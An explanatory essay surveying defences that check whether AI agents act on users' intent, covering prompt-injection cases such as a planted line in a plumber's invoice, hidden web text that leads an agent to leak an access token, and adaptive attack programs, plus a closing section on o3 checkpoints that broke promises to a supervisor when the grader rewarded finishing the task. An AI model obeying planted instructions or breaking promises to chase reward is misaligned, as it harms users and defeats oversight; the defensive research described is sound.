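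Sequeira and Iqbal's most quoted result is that Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful attacks on AgentDojo and AgentDyn and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs. But they tested that version on the same runs they had used to fit its rules. On held-out runs, the figures were 93.2% and 87.1%. They also built a larger collection of 5,380 runs. In a held-out test on that collection, a version with a trained classifier blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs. When they trained that version only on their own collection and tested it on the two older benchmarks, it still blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of legitimate runs, so an operator who installed it for unfamiliar work could expect many false alarms.

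Sequeira and Iqbal partly blame the benchmarks. In a typical AgentDojo request, the user tells the agent to read a file and pay the bill, so the payee and the amount come only from the file. They think a real user would usually state at least one of these. Careful users may, but people will also want to make requests like the one to pay the plumber's invoice, which gives only a limit.

Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent's own model to report where each value came from. It compares some of these reports with the source text, but Sequeira and Iqbal admit that it still depends on the model.

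Sequeira and Iqbal discuss a case much like the altered invoice, in which a file supplies an account number that Agent-Sentry has never seen. Only the judge can decide this case. It checks whether the number came from the text describing the bill or from a passage that gives orders, and blocks the payment if it came from such a passage. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that a thief who prints a new number on a convincing invoice may get through. The payment prompted by the plumber's line would probably get through too, since its account number and amount come from an ordinary invoice.

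### Is there evidence for the step?

Many agent errors involve no attacker. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents ProvenanceGuard, a tool designed to catch agents that misunderstand a request or make assumptions about it. It checks only calls that change something, such as payments, and requires evidence for each part of the call.

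The first stage asks whether the tool fits the step that the agent is trying to carry out. An agent that should request 30 dollars from Daniel must not use the tool that sends him money. The second stage asks whether the values have support. Let $a$ be the values in the call, each a pair of a parameter $p$ and a value $v$, and let $E(q,h)$ be the facts in the user's request $q$ and the history $h$ of earlier tool calls and their results. The call passes only if it is a suitable way to carry out the step and

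$$\forall (p,v) \in a \;\; \exists e \in E(q,h) : \text{DerivedFrom}(p,v,e)$$

Every value in the action must follow from some fact in the request or the history. A payment of 204 euros on an invoice for 240 would fail this check.

The third stage checks whether the request and history support a different action equally well. If they do, ProvenanceGuard stops the agent so that the user can say which action they meant. The model that looks for alternatives doesn't receive the proposed call, so it can't just generate a justification for it. If the inbox contains invoices from two plumbers, this stage should stop the agent before it pays the wrong one.

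She and her colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with a single prompt that asks a model whether an action is misaligned, and averaged the results over 11 models. On runs from Agent-SafetyBench, which mostly involved vague requests, the single prompt missed 44.3% of the misaligned runs and ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1%. On WorkBench, a set of office tasks, the single prompt missed 32.4% and ProvenanceGuard missed 18.7%. The large improvement is therefore mainly in noticing vague requests.

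The false alarms are harder to assess. On WorkBench, ProvenanceGuard interrupted 13.0% of the runs that had done the task correctly, compared with 31.2% for the single prompt. On Agent-SafetyBench, it interrupted 14.5% of the aligned runs, compared with 10.9% for the single prompt. The difference on Agent-SafetyBench wasn't statistically significant, but there were only 34 aligned runs, and She and colleagues warn against reading much into the result.

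ProvenanceGuard isn't meant to defend against prompt injection, and it couldn't do so alone. In the altered invoice example, the email is part of the history, so there is evidence for the thief's account number. The check also exempts text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, which could contain private data. Its first stage uses the agent's own plan as the standard. If that plan departs from the request, a step can be well supported and still be wrong, as She and colleagues point out. A false note in memory about what the user wants could lead the agent to make such a plan.

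Evidence for an action is also different from its cause, a distinction Wang and colleagues draw for traces in general. An agent that obeys the plumber's line has all the evidence ProvenanceGuard requires, even if that evidence didn't affect what the agent did.

### Can anyone verify intent?

CaMeL's policies and COBRA's limits can show definitively whether a call follows a rule. Task Shield, AgentVisor and ProvenanceGuard rely on a model's judgment of what the user wants. Bhatia and Neuman object to calling both kinds of result "verified". They want systems to report rule checks as pass or fail, and model judgments as explicitly uncertain scores.

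A system can later confirm that a payment stayed under 500 euros, but it can't check in the same way whether the user wanted the payment. User feedback is a poor substitute, because people judge an action partly by how it turned out and often tolerate things they didn't ask for.

This leads to what Bhatia and Neuman call the calibration paradox. Suppose a system acts whenever its intent score is above 0.9. To know whether that cutoff is sensible, its designers need to know how often users wanted the actions that scored 0.9, but feedback shows only how often users accepted them. If the designers raise the cutoff to be safe, the system asks for confirmation so often that people start to approve everything without reading it.

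The best reply is that an estimate can be good enough for some decisions even if it is never certain. Bhatia and Neuman accept much of this themselves, and recommend that the cutoff depend mainly on whether the action can be reversed. A simple calculation shows why this helps. Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants the payment, $B$ the benefit of making it now if they do, and $L$ the loss if they don't. Acting is worthwhile on average when

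$$pB > (1-p)L, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{L}{L+B}$$

Suppose paying on time saves a late fee of 10 euros, and a wrong payment loses the full 240. The agent should pay only if $p$ is above $240/250 = 0.96$. If the bank holds the payment for a day and lets the user cancel it, the average loss from a wrong payment might fall to 10 euros, which would lower the cutoff to $0.5$. An error of five percentage points in the estimate of $p$ could easily change the first decision but would rarely change the second.

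There is also more ground truth than Bhatia and Neuman suggest, at least for clear requests. When two of ProvenanceGuard's developers independently labelled 188 runs as aligned or misaligned, they disagreed on only eight. They judged what the request supports, which may differ from what the user privately had in mind, but American agency law uses a similar standard, based on what an agent could reasonably believe from what the principal conveyed. Designers can calibrate a score against such labels if the requests come from the setting where the agent will work. Otherwise, the score may raise false alarms, as Agent-Sentry did on unfamiliar benchmarks.

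Stopping an agent can also do permanent harm, so reversibility doesn't always favour caution. In Bhatia and Neuman's main example, an agent pays a deposit to reserve a flat, and then the letting agency's agent demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor halts the transaction, and the user loses the deposit and the flat. Bhatia and Neuman think the system should have explained the choice to the user before it stopped. They also suspect that easy reversal will tempt developers to lower their cutoffs and let the agent guess more often, although nobody has measured this in working systems. To counter this, they propose that every reversal count permanently against the agent responsible.

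A delay before payment helps when the agent has chosen the wrong payee or amount, because it gives the user time to notice. It doesn't help with the payment prompted by the plumber's line. The system would correctly estimate that the user wants the plumber to get 240 euros, and a user who checked the pending payment would find no reason to cancel it.

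## Can re-running the agent show which input drove the action?

The two agents that paid the plumber left identical traces, although the user's request prompted one payment and the line in the email prompted the other. A counterfactual test, which re-runs an agent with one input changed to see whether its action changes, might tell them apart. Bishop's sensitivity condition is similar, since it requires that behaviour would have differed to match a different intention. Developers can give a language model the same text again with one passage altered, whereas nobody can return the climber to the moment before he let go and give him a different thought.

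Re-running the agent also lets an auditor test which input drove an action without relying on the agent's own explanation. AgentTracer, which reconstructs attacks after they happen, relies on the reasoning the agent wrote down. AttriGuard, designed by He and colleagues, avoids using that reasoning because a model that has followed a planted instruction can also generate a legitimate-sounding reason for doing so.

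### Weakening the instructions and keeping the facts

According to AttriGuard, the user's request normally supplies control, meaning it determines what the agent is trying to do, and outside text supplies only evidence. A planted instruction has to supply control too, or the agent would carry on with the user's task. If a developer could remove the control from the outside text and leave the evidence, the agent should still make a payment that the user asked for but no longer take an action that only the attacker wanted.

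He and colleagues express this as a difference between two probabilities. Let $p_t(c)$ be the probability that the agent proposes the tool call $c$ at step $t$. Let $p_t^{(0)}(c)$ be the probability when the outside text still informs the agent but no longer steers it. The control effect of the outside text on the call is

$$\mathrm{CE}_t(c) = \log p_t(c) - \log p_t^{(0)}(c)$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that an email contains the plumber's invoice and a planted line telling the agent to forward the user's mail. The agent forwards the mail with probability 0.6 when it reads the email as written, and 0.002 when the line is neutralized. The control effect is $\ln(0.6/0.002) \approx 5.7$. The agent pays the invoice with probabilities 0.98 and 0.97 in the same two cases, so the control effect on the payment is about 0.01. The planted line made the agent much more likely to forward the mail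 but barely affected whether it paid the invoice.

AttriGuard can't measure this directly. Commercial models often hide their probabilities, and anyone who wanted to remove exactly the words that steered the agent towards a call would already need to know which words those were. AttriGuard therefore weakens all outside text in the same way, whatever the agent has proposed, and checks whether the call appears again:

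1. The agent proposes a tool call, and AttriGuard holds it back.
2. A second language model rewrites the outside text. It turns code-like structures into plain sentences, and it turns anything addressed to the reader into a report. The plumber's line becomes a statement that the email asks AI assistants to pay at once. A stricter setting also weakens claims that one thing is necessary for another.
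3. The agent chooses its step again. It has the same request and the same record of its earlier actions, but it sees the rewritten text.
4. AttriGuard compares the two choices. The call survives if the second choice includes the same tool with the same values. If only the values differ, a model judges whether the call still fits the user's task. If the tool is missing, AttriGuard blocks the call and warns the agent to keep to the user's task.

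Holding the earlier actions fixed matters because agents vary from run to run. Otherwise, a second run might search the inbox differently, and such differences would build up until the two runs no longer matched, even without an attack. The original run keeps the full text throughout because rewriting can lose details needed for a payment.

### How well AttriGuard works

He et al. tested AttriGuard with four models on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, and compared it with 13 other defences. No attack with fixed wording succeeded against AttriGuard. The average loss in completed tasks was about 3%, but it varied by model. On AgentDojo without attacks, the share of tasks completed rose from 57.6% to 67.4% with AttriGuard for an agent running Gemini 2.5, and fell from 59.8% to 54.4% for one running Llama 3.3. AttriGuard roughly doubles the number of tokens and triples the running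 time, which is much less overhead than CaMeL adds.

Llama's completion rate fell by about 20% on the travel tasks, which take up to 18 tool calls. Each call has to pass its own test, so small error rates accumulate. If a legitimate call passed 97% of the time, all 18 would pass with probability $0.97^{18} \approx 0.58$.

Another experiment supports the idea that the wording of the text is what controls the agent. With GPT-4.1-mini, 12.2% of attacks succeeded when AttriGuard only flattened code-like structures, and none succeeded when it also turned instructions into reports. Letting the agent act directly on the rewritten text also stopped the attacks, but the agent completed 61.8% of ordinary tasks instead of 70.6%.

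Attackers can revise their wording, so He and colleagues also wrote a program that did this automatically. It had a description of the defence, could see which calls the defence blocked, and tried up to 200 times on each of 61 AgentDojo cases. They compared AttriGuard, on its strictest setting, with the defences that had done best against fixed attacks: PromptArmor, which uses a model to delete planted instructions; PIGuard, a trained detector; MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection; and MELON, which re-runs the agent without the user's request.

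| Defence | Adaptive attacks that succeeded, Gemini 2.5 | Adaptive attacks that succeeded, Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | not tested | 24.6% |
| PromptArmor | 29.5% | 41.0% |
| PIGuard | 52.5% | 55.7% |
| MELON | 82.0% | not tested |

With 500 attempts per case on Gemini, the attack success rate against MELON rose to 90.2%, while the rate against AttriGuard didn't change. The sample is small (6.6% of 61 cases is four), but the gap between AttriGuard and the other defences is too large for sample size to explain.

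### Varying the request instead

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changes the other main input, replacing the user's request with a neutral one that asks the agent to summarize the outside text and carry out any instructions in it. If the agent then proposes a call similar to one from the original run, MELON treats the call as one that didn't need the user's request and stops the agent. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, this cut the average attack success rate from 16.1% to 0.24%. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 80.4% to 68.0% and roughly doubled the cost.

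Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. Nearly three-quarters succeeded through the agent's written reply, which might recommend an expensive purchase, for example, so MELON had no tool call to compare.

AttriGuard tests whether the user's request would have produced the action without being steered by outside text, while MELON tests whether the outside text would have produced it without the request. The two tests usually agree when an attacker wants something the user doesn't, such as a copy of the inbox. They can disagree when the attacker and the user want the same payment.

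Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, put the request and the outside text on one scale. They remove each item $X$ from the context $C$ in turn and measure how far the probability of the proposed action $Y$ falls:

$$\Delta_X(Y) = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)$$

If a tool's output supports a consequential action more than the request does, a model removes instructions from that output and the agent chooses again. To save time, a smaller model than the agent computes the probabilities, so the scores describe what the smaller model depends on, which may differ from what the agent depends on. In a conference presentation, Kim and colleagues summarize the normal case, in which the request has more influence, as "The agent acts because the user asked for it." The scores don't quite support this, because the request can raise the probability of an action without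 supplying the action's goal.

*Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) describes CausalTrace, a system that works out the counterfactual without re-running the agent. It builds a causal model from the recorded run, with links for data passed between steps, trust that carried over, and steps that made later ones possible. It then calculates whether the harm would have occurred if the planted content had been blocked. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to add a reaction to a post on a software site. Text hidden on the page leads the agent, over several steps, to create an access token and send it to an attacker. Each step could be innocent by itself, so it helps to test the whole sequence. But the result depends on the accuracy of the causal model, and a missing link could hide the influence an auditor is looking for.

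*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for explaining an agent's decisions, including those that cause no obvious error. The method reveals the agent's history one item at a time and records how much each item raises the probability of the action the agent eventually took. Within the most influential items, it scores each sentence by how far the probability falls without it and how much of the probability remains when the sentence stands alone. In one case, a customer asks about a delayed parcel and the agent issues a refund. The scores point to a memory of earlier refunds that had earned good ratings. This agent resembles the one that makes transfers for their own sake, except that its habit comes from a stored note, which a re-run can leave out. Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs they had constructed, so its general accuracy is still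 unclear.

| Method | What it varies | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard | The instruction-like wording of outside text | Whether the tool call survives |
| MELON | The user's request | Whether a similar call appears anyway |
| CausalArmor | The request and each tool output, removed in turn | Which removal lowers the action's probability most |
| CausalTrace | The planted content, within a causal model | Whether the harm would still have occurred |
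| Qian and colleagues' scores | How much of the history the model sees, then single sentences | Changes in the action's probability |

### The altered invoice

When a thief has changed the account number on the plumber's invoice, the agent proposes to pay the thief 240 euros. AttriGuard rewrites the email but keeps the 240-euro bill and the thief's account number, because it is supposed to preserve facts. The agent chooses again, given the same request and the same earlier search, and proposes the same payment. Because the tool and the values match, AttriGuard allows the call without consulting the judge, and the thief gets the money.

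AttriGuard identifies the cause correctly, because the user's request supplied the goal and left the email to supply the account number. He et al. acknowledge that when a user delegates this much, a causal test can't verify that the outside content is authentic.

MELON would also miss the theft. The altered invoice contains no instruction, so an agent with the neutral request would summarize it and pay nothing. CausalArmor would probably detect that the payment depended heavily on the email, but its cleaning removes instructions and keeps facts, so the account number would remain. CausalTrace could show that the thief wouldn't have been paid without the false number, but an auditor would have to suspect the number before running that calculation. The same calculation would also show that an honest plumber's payment depended on the number in the honest invoice.

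Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) examine that last difficulty in *Influence Is Not Authority*. They built 24 pairs of cases in which the agent took an action the user had authorized. In one pair, the action was a transfer to Alice, and her account number came from the user in one version and from a legitimate banking tool in the other. They scored the pairs with their own reconstruction of CausalArmor's measure, using two models. All 24 actions looked more like attacks when the value came from the tool.

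They then compared this with a real violation, such as sending the money to Mallory instead. The unauthorized action scored worse than the authorized one, by an average of 0.53 points with one model and 0.46 with the other. But the harmless change of source moved the score by 1.18 and 1.01 points, about twice as far. A cutoff lenient enough to pass every authorized action would have caught only 25% or 37.5% of the unauthorized ones. If an auditor tested the honest plumber's invoice this way, much of the score would reflect the agent looking up the account number, as the user wanted.

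AttriGuard weakens outside text without deleting it, which should work better, but in another test on the 24 constructed cases it blocked 47.1% of authorized actions and 36.3% of unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Unauthorized calls were more likely to match the second run exactly, so more of them passed without review. Among the calls that reached the judge, AttriGuard blocked 85% of the unauthorized ones and 66% of the authorized ones.

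AttriGuard did much better when Ahad and colleagues let agents work through 14 tasks from start to finish. When the outside text contained a conflicting instruction, the unauthorized result occurred in 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9% with it. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorized call, the agent went back and did what the user wanted in 12 of 13 cases, but it never recovered in the nine cases where AttriGuard blocked an authorized call. The researchers also found a programming error in the version they tested, which let 18 of 168 consequential calls run unchecked after an earlier block. A small patch fixed the error, but it would undermine any claim that every action in a run had passed the test.

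### Where delegation ends

He and colleagues removed 4 of AgentDojo's 96 user tasks and 62 of its 944 attack cases from their tests to exclude attacks that need no tool and cases of full delegation, such as the to-do list that an attacker can edit. All nine false alarms that Zhu and colleagues' MELON raised with GPT-4o also involved delegation, because the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source. The agent was doing what its user had asked, even if, as Zhu and colleagues argue, these cases were real security risks.

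He and colleagues treat a case as out of scope if the user has authorized outside text to fully determine the very action or value that the attacker is after. The same request can therefore be in or out of scope, depending on what the attacker wants. When the user asks the agent to pay the plumber's invoice, an attack that forwards the user's mail is in scope, but one that replaces the account number probably isn't. The user might reasonably object that they authorized the plumber to name the account, not whoever edited the email, but the agent would respond to the same number in the same way whoever had written it.

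Partial delegation is harder to mark off. The more a user leaves to outside text, the less extra control an attacker needs. In the adaptive tests, every attack that got past AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The program replaced the order to visit it with a mention that more information was available there. The agent still visited the site as a plausible part of the user's task, so the call survived. According to He and colleagues, this isn't a wrong attribution, since the attacker's aim overlapped with what the task might allow. But someone must still decide which intermediate steps a request allows. If the plumber's email says that part of the bill is now payable to a supplier, users could easily disagree about whether "pay the plumber's invoice" covers the second payment.

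It helps to ask about each part of an action separately. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) labels which sources may determine the choice of tool and which may determine each value. Under such a scheme, the plumber's email could determine the amount to pay but not whether to pay. The labels still require judgment. When three outside annotators applied the rules to 300 examples, their agreement was 67% across all four labels and 85% on the narrower question of whether an item was an unauthorized competitor.

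### When either input would have been enough

Overdetermination occurs when an effect has more than one cause and each would have been sufficient. The plumber's line creates this problem if an agent would have paid because of the request alone and also because of the line alone. Suppose we can remove the line and leave the invoice in place, and can replace the request with "list my unpaid bills". These probabilities are invented:

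| User asks for payment | Email contains the line | Probability that the agent pays |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.98 |
| yes | no | 0.96 |
| no | yes | 0.95 |
| no | no | 0.01 |

AttriGuard would let the payment through, because the agent still pays when the line has no force. MELON would probably raise an alarm, because the agent still pays without the request. If we remove one input at a time, as CausalArmor does, neither seems to matter much:

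$$\Delta_{\text{request}} = \ln\frac{0.98}{0.95} \approx 0.03, \qquad \Delta_{\text{line}} = \ln\frac{0.98}{0.96} \approx 0.02$$

Removing both together lowers the log-probability by $\ln(0.98/0.01) \approx 4.6$. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in groups of agents. If every agent has an identical copy, removing any one agent makes no difference, so a test that removes them one at a time gives none of them credit.

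Testing every combination reveals the overlap. Liao and colleagues do this with eight items of context, which requires 256 versions of each prompt. For two items, their measure of interaction reduces to a short sum. Using log-probabilities from the table, it is

$$\ln 0.98 - \ln 0.96 - \ln 0.95 + \ln 0.01 \approx -4.5$$

A large negative number shows that the request and the line can substitute for each other, but not which of them produced this payment.

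Hidden substitutes of this kind also occur in tests with real models. In an example from Liao and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send a contract to Alice. A trusted directory gives her address, and an untrusted note names someone else. The agent may send the contract correctly and yet follow the note if the directory entry is missing. In 2.4% of comparisons across 450 constructed tasks, the agent was right with the full context, wrong when the researchers removed a piece of valid evidence, and right again when they also removed the unauthorized items. The rate in ordinary use could be quite different, but an auditor who deletes the note and sees no change can't conclude that the agent would always ignore it.

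Philosophers of causation know this difficulty well. In 1973, David Lewis proposed analysing causation in terms of what would have happened without the cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, he later revised his theory substantially because of doubts about preemption, in which one cause produces the effect but another would have produced it if the first had not. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that even sophisticated counterfactual accounts still have trouble with such cases. They propose setting aside the information about whether the effect occurred, then asking whether the supposed cause would bring it about. If we consider only the request, the line and the payment, both inputs seem to qualify as causes under this test.

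The tester therefore has to choose a counterfactual, and the best choice depends on what the test is for. AttriGuard's choice makes sense for preventing harm, because blocking a payment that the user wants helps nobody. A test of whether the agent takes goals from strangers works better if it keeps the line and changes the request to a similar one, such as the request for a list. MELON's neutral request suits this second test less well because it tells the agent to carry out any instructions it finds, so even an agent that normally ignores such lines might pay.

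Asking the agent for a list can reveal that it tends to obey such lines, which a user would want to know. But the agent may not have acted on that tendency this time. Suppose one agent starts from the user's request and looks for instructions elsewhere only when the request doesn't ask it to pay anything. Another obeys any instruction it finds in an email and follows the request only when it finds none. Both agents could produce exactly the probabilities in the table. Yet when the request and the line are both present, the first agent pays because the user asked, while the second pays because of the line.

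No combination of these inputs will distinguish the two agents, because they differ only in what happens inside the model between reading the email and making the call. This difference hardly matters to someone deciding whether to keep using either agent, since strangers can exploit both, but it could matter a good deal to a court that wants to know whom the agent was working for when it made this payment.

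## Can it be shown that the agent itself was aiming at the user's goal?

An agent can pay the plumber for the wrong reason even when nobody has planted anything in the inbox. Suppose again that the agent's supplier earns a fee on every transfer, and that training has led the agent to pursue that fee. Re-running the agent with weakened outside text would not reveal this aim, because it comes from training.

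### Guaranteeing the outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that applies to software. An agent intended to cause an outcome if a different action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If something else were sure to destroy the car, he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, although he knew the fire would.

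The formal version uses a structural causal influence model. This is a diagram of causes and effects with three kinds of variable: the agent's decision, chance variables, and utilities, which are numbers for how good the results are for the agent. For the plumber's invoice, it might look like this:

```
decision --> transfer --> plumber has his money --> utility
             transfer --> supplier has its fee  --> utility
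decision --> effort of paying ------------------> utility
```

Suppose an agent values each result it cares about at 10 and subtracts 1 for the effort of paying. With these invented figures, three agents would value their options as follows.

| What happens | Agent that values the plumber's payment | Agent that values the fee | Agent that values both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays the invoice | 9 | 9 | 19 |
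| Agent does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent does nothing, but the plumber is sure to get his money | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent does nothing, but the supplier is sure to get its fee | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent does nothing, but both are sure to be paid | 10 | 10 | 20 |

All three agents pay, and their traces could be identical. But if the plumber were sure to get his money anyway, the agent that values his payment would do better by doing nothing (10) than by paying (9), so it intended to pay him. For the agent that values the fee, doing nothing would still be worth 0, so it would still pay, which shows that it didn't intend to pay him. The agent that values both would give up the transfer only if both results were guaranteed, so it intended both.

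In symbols, the central condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_U U\Big] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum_U U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Big]$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy $\pi$. On the right, the agent follows an alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$, but the variables in $Y$ keep the values they would have had under $\pi$, at least in the background circumstances $W$. The agent intends the outcomes in $Y$ only if no smaller choice of $Y$ or $W$ would meet the condition, which excludes side effects. For the agent that values only the plumber's payment, guaranteeing both the payment and the fee would meet the condition, but guaranteeing the payment alone is enough, so the agent does not intend the fee.

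Ward and colleagues prove that an intended outcome must lie on a causal path from the decision to some utility, and that the decision must be an actual cause of the outcome in the agent's own model of the world. For the agent that values only the fee, the path ends at the plumber's money. A provenance trace can't show where the path ends, because it records what led to the payment but not how much the agent valued it.

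### Trying the definition on real systems

Agents' logs don't list their utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. An observer fixes an outcome and watches whether the agent changes its policy. If $\Gamma(M)$ is the policy the agent adopts in situation $M$, the test is whether

$$\Gamma(M) \ne \Gamma(M_{Y_{\pi|W}})$$

again for the smallest suitable $Y$ and $W$. An auditor could tell the invoice agent that the user has already paid the plumber in cash. An agent that values the plumber's payment should now leave the invoice alone, while an agent that values the fee has as much reason to pay as before. The two versions of the definition provably agree if the agent makes the best choice in every changed situation and switches only when switching is strictly better. Language models are at best roughly like this.

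The clearest example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. Researchers trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the program still ran to the end of the level, so it hadn't been running there to collect the coin. A program trained on levels with the coin in many different places did change course for the coin.

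Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4 in a few conversations. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin instead, so under the definition, it had intended the user to get help.

In another conversation, GPT-4 translated some instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably alerted GPT-4 to what it was translating, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm, so the refusal is weak evidence that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. The auditor who mentions a cash payment faces the same difficulty, because mentioning it might also make the agent suspicious of the whole request.

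In a follow-up with many more examples, Ward, Yang and colleagues (*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, 2024) gave models multiple-choice questions, such as what to suggest to a user with a headache. They then told the models that the user had already followed the suggestion, and checked whether they switched to another helpful option. GPT-4, two Claude models and the largest Llama and Mistral models scored almost perfectly. However, GPT-4 had written the questions, and switching from one sensible answer to another is a fairly easy test.

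The researchers also tested whether models intend harmful means to a goal, such as spreading rumours about a superior whose job the user wants. No model consistently chose the harmful option when it was useful and dropped it when it wasn't. Two Llama chat models typically chose it in both situations, and because they didn't adapt, they don't count as intending the harm. An agent that makes pointless transfers out of habit wouldn't count as intending them either, so that result shouldn't reassure its user.

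*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts the definition but applies it to a system's design, asking whether the system was built that way in order to cause an outcome. This could show that the supplier intended the fee even if the agent acted only out of habit.

### The nervous driver

Ward and colleagues discuss one deviant causal chain, which is similar to Davidson's climber example. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Ward and colleagues conclude that Louis didn't intentionally kill his uncle, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was, so in his own model of the situation, running over the pedestrian doesn't kill his uncle.

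The verdict is right, but only because Louis doesn't know the person he hits is his uncle. The definition doesn't consider whether nerves caused the swerve. Suppose Louis recognizes his uncle in the road and is so unnerved that he loses control. If we model the swerve as a decision, the definition counts it as intentional, since staying on the road would have been just as good for Louis if his uncle were sure to die anyway. We can avoid this result by denying that the swerve was a decision. But the definition takes the list of decisions as given, so we would have ruled out the deviant case before applying it.

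The crash that repeated last year's transfer has the same structure. The definition correctly implies that the agent opened the email in order to get the plumber paid, but it doesn't apply to the transfer, because the agent never decided to make it. Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts, which they distinguish from intentional action. An auditor can use the definition to identify the agent's aim, but still needs something like Bishop's or Shepherd's conditions to tell whether that aim produced the payment in the right way.

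### Goals as patterns of adaptation

In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat a goal as whatever an agent's behaviour adapts to serve. In their example, Mr Jones runs his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. If someone planted grass that needed less water, he would probably water it less. Their diagram includes extra variables for mechanisms, such as how grass responds to water and how Mr Jones decides when to water it. An arrow from the first mechanism to the second means that he adapts to changes in the grass.

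This approach changes how the world works, whereas Ward and colleagues fix an outcome. If the plumber stopped taking bank transfers, an agent working for the user would look for another way to pay him. If the supplier dropped its fee, only an agent working for the fee would lose interest. MacDermott and colleagues also ask how similar the goals are behind an agent's different decisions, which would help show whether the fee affected one payment or all of them.

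Ordinary logs may contain some evidence of this kind. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes a legal test from Duff, under which people intend an effect if they would consider the act a failure without it. Suppose the bank takes the fee but returns the plumber's 240 euros. An agent that tries again by a cheaper route is treating the plumber's not getting the money as a failure. If it reports success and moves on, that suggests it had a different goal or didn't notice the money had come back.

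Measuring how well an agent's behaviour achieves a goal isn't enough to show that the agent was aiming at it. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes an "intention quotient" between 0 and 1 that measures how close an agent comes to the best way of achieving an outcome. All three agents in the table would score highly for getting the plumber paid.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively. When a mouse runs towards some cheese in a maze, its goal could be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. More trials can rule out some descriptions, but a more specific goal will always fit the same behaviour. They conclude that measures of goals show only how well a chosen model fits the system. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive limits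 on how well anyone can predict an agent's actions in new situations from its behaviour alone, even if the agent acts on a model of the world.

These are good reasons to doubt any complete description of an agent's goal. An auditor of the invoice payment has the easier task of comparing two named candidate goals, and can choose situations in which they would lead to different actions. There is also some evidence that goal-directedness is a stable property. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), the models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks.

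A model can stray from a goal without having a rival one. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes. When a locked door blocked the route, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Keys usually matter in such puzzles, so this looks more like a habit than a goal of collecting keys. The invoice agent could have a similar habit of paying whatever looks like a bill.

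### Working for the grader

An agent that aims for a high score can pass all of these tests. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training strengthens whatever scores well. A model might learn to pay the plumber because it expects a high score for doing so. It would stop if it learned of the cash payment, since a sensible grader would penalize paying twice, and it would find another way to pay if transfers stopped working.

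Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate the two aims. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure this, they trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook passages. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers a feature $f$ and a developer that prefers the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. If $R$ is how often a model's output has the feature, $G$ is the grader and $D$ the developer, the measure is

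$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A model's score is negative if it follows the developer and positive if it follows the grader. The developer's preferences must oppose the grader's because a model that learns only what the grader likes might infer that users like it too, and do it for the users' sake. The researchers changed the models' beliefs through training because a capable model may disbelieve claims in a prompt or recognize them as a test.

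They applied this to saved stages of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but couldn't finish its work without the tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these results:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
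|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

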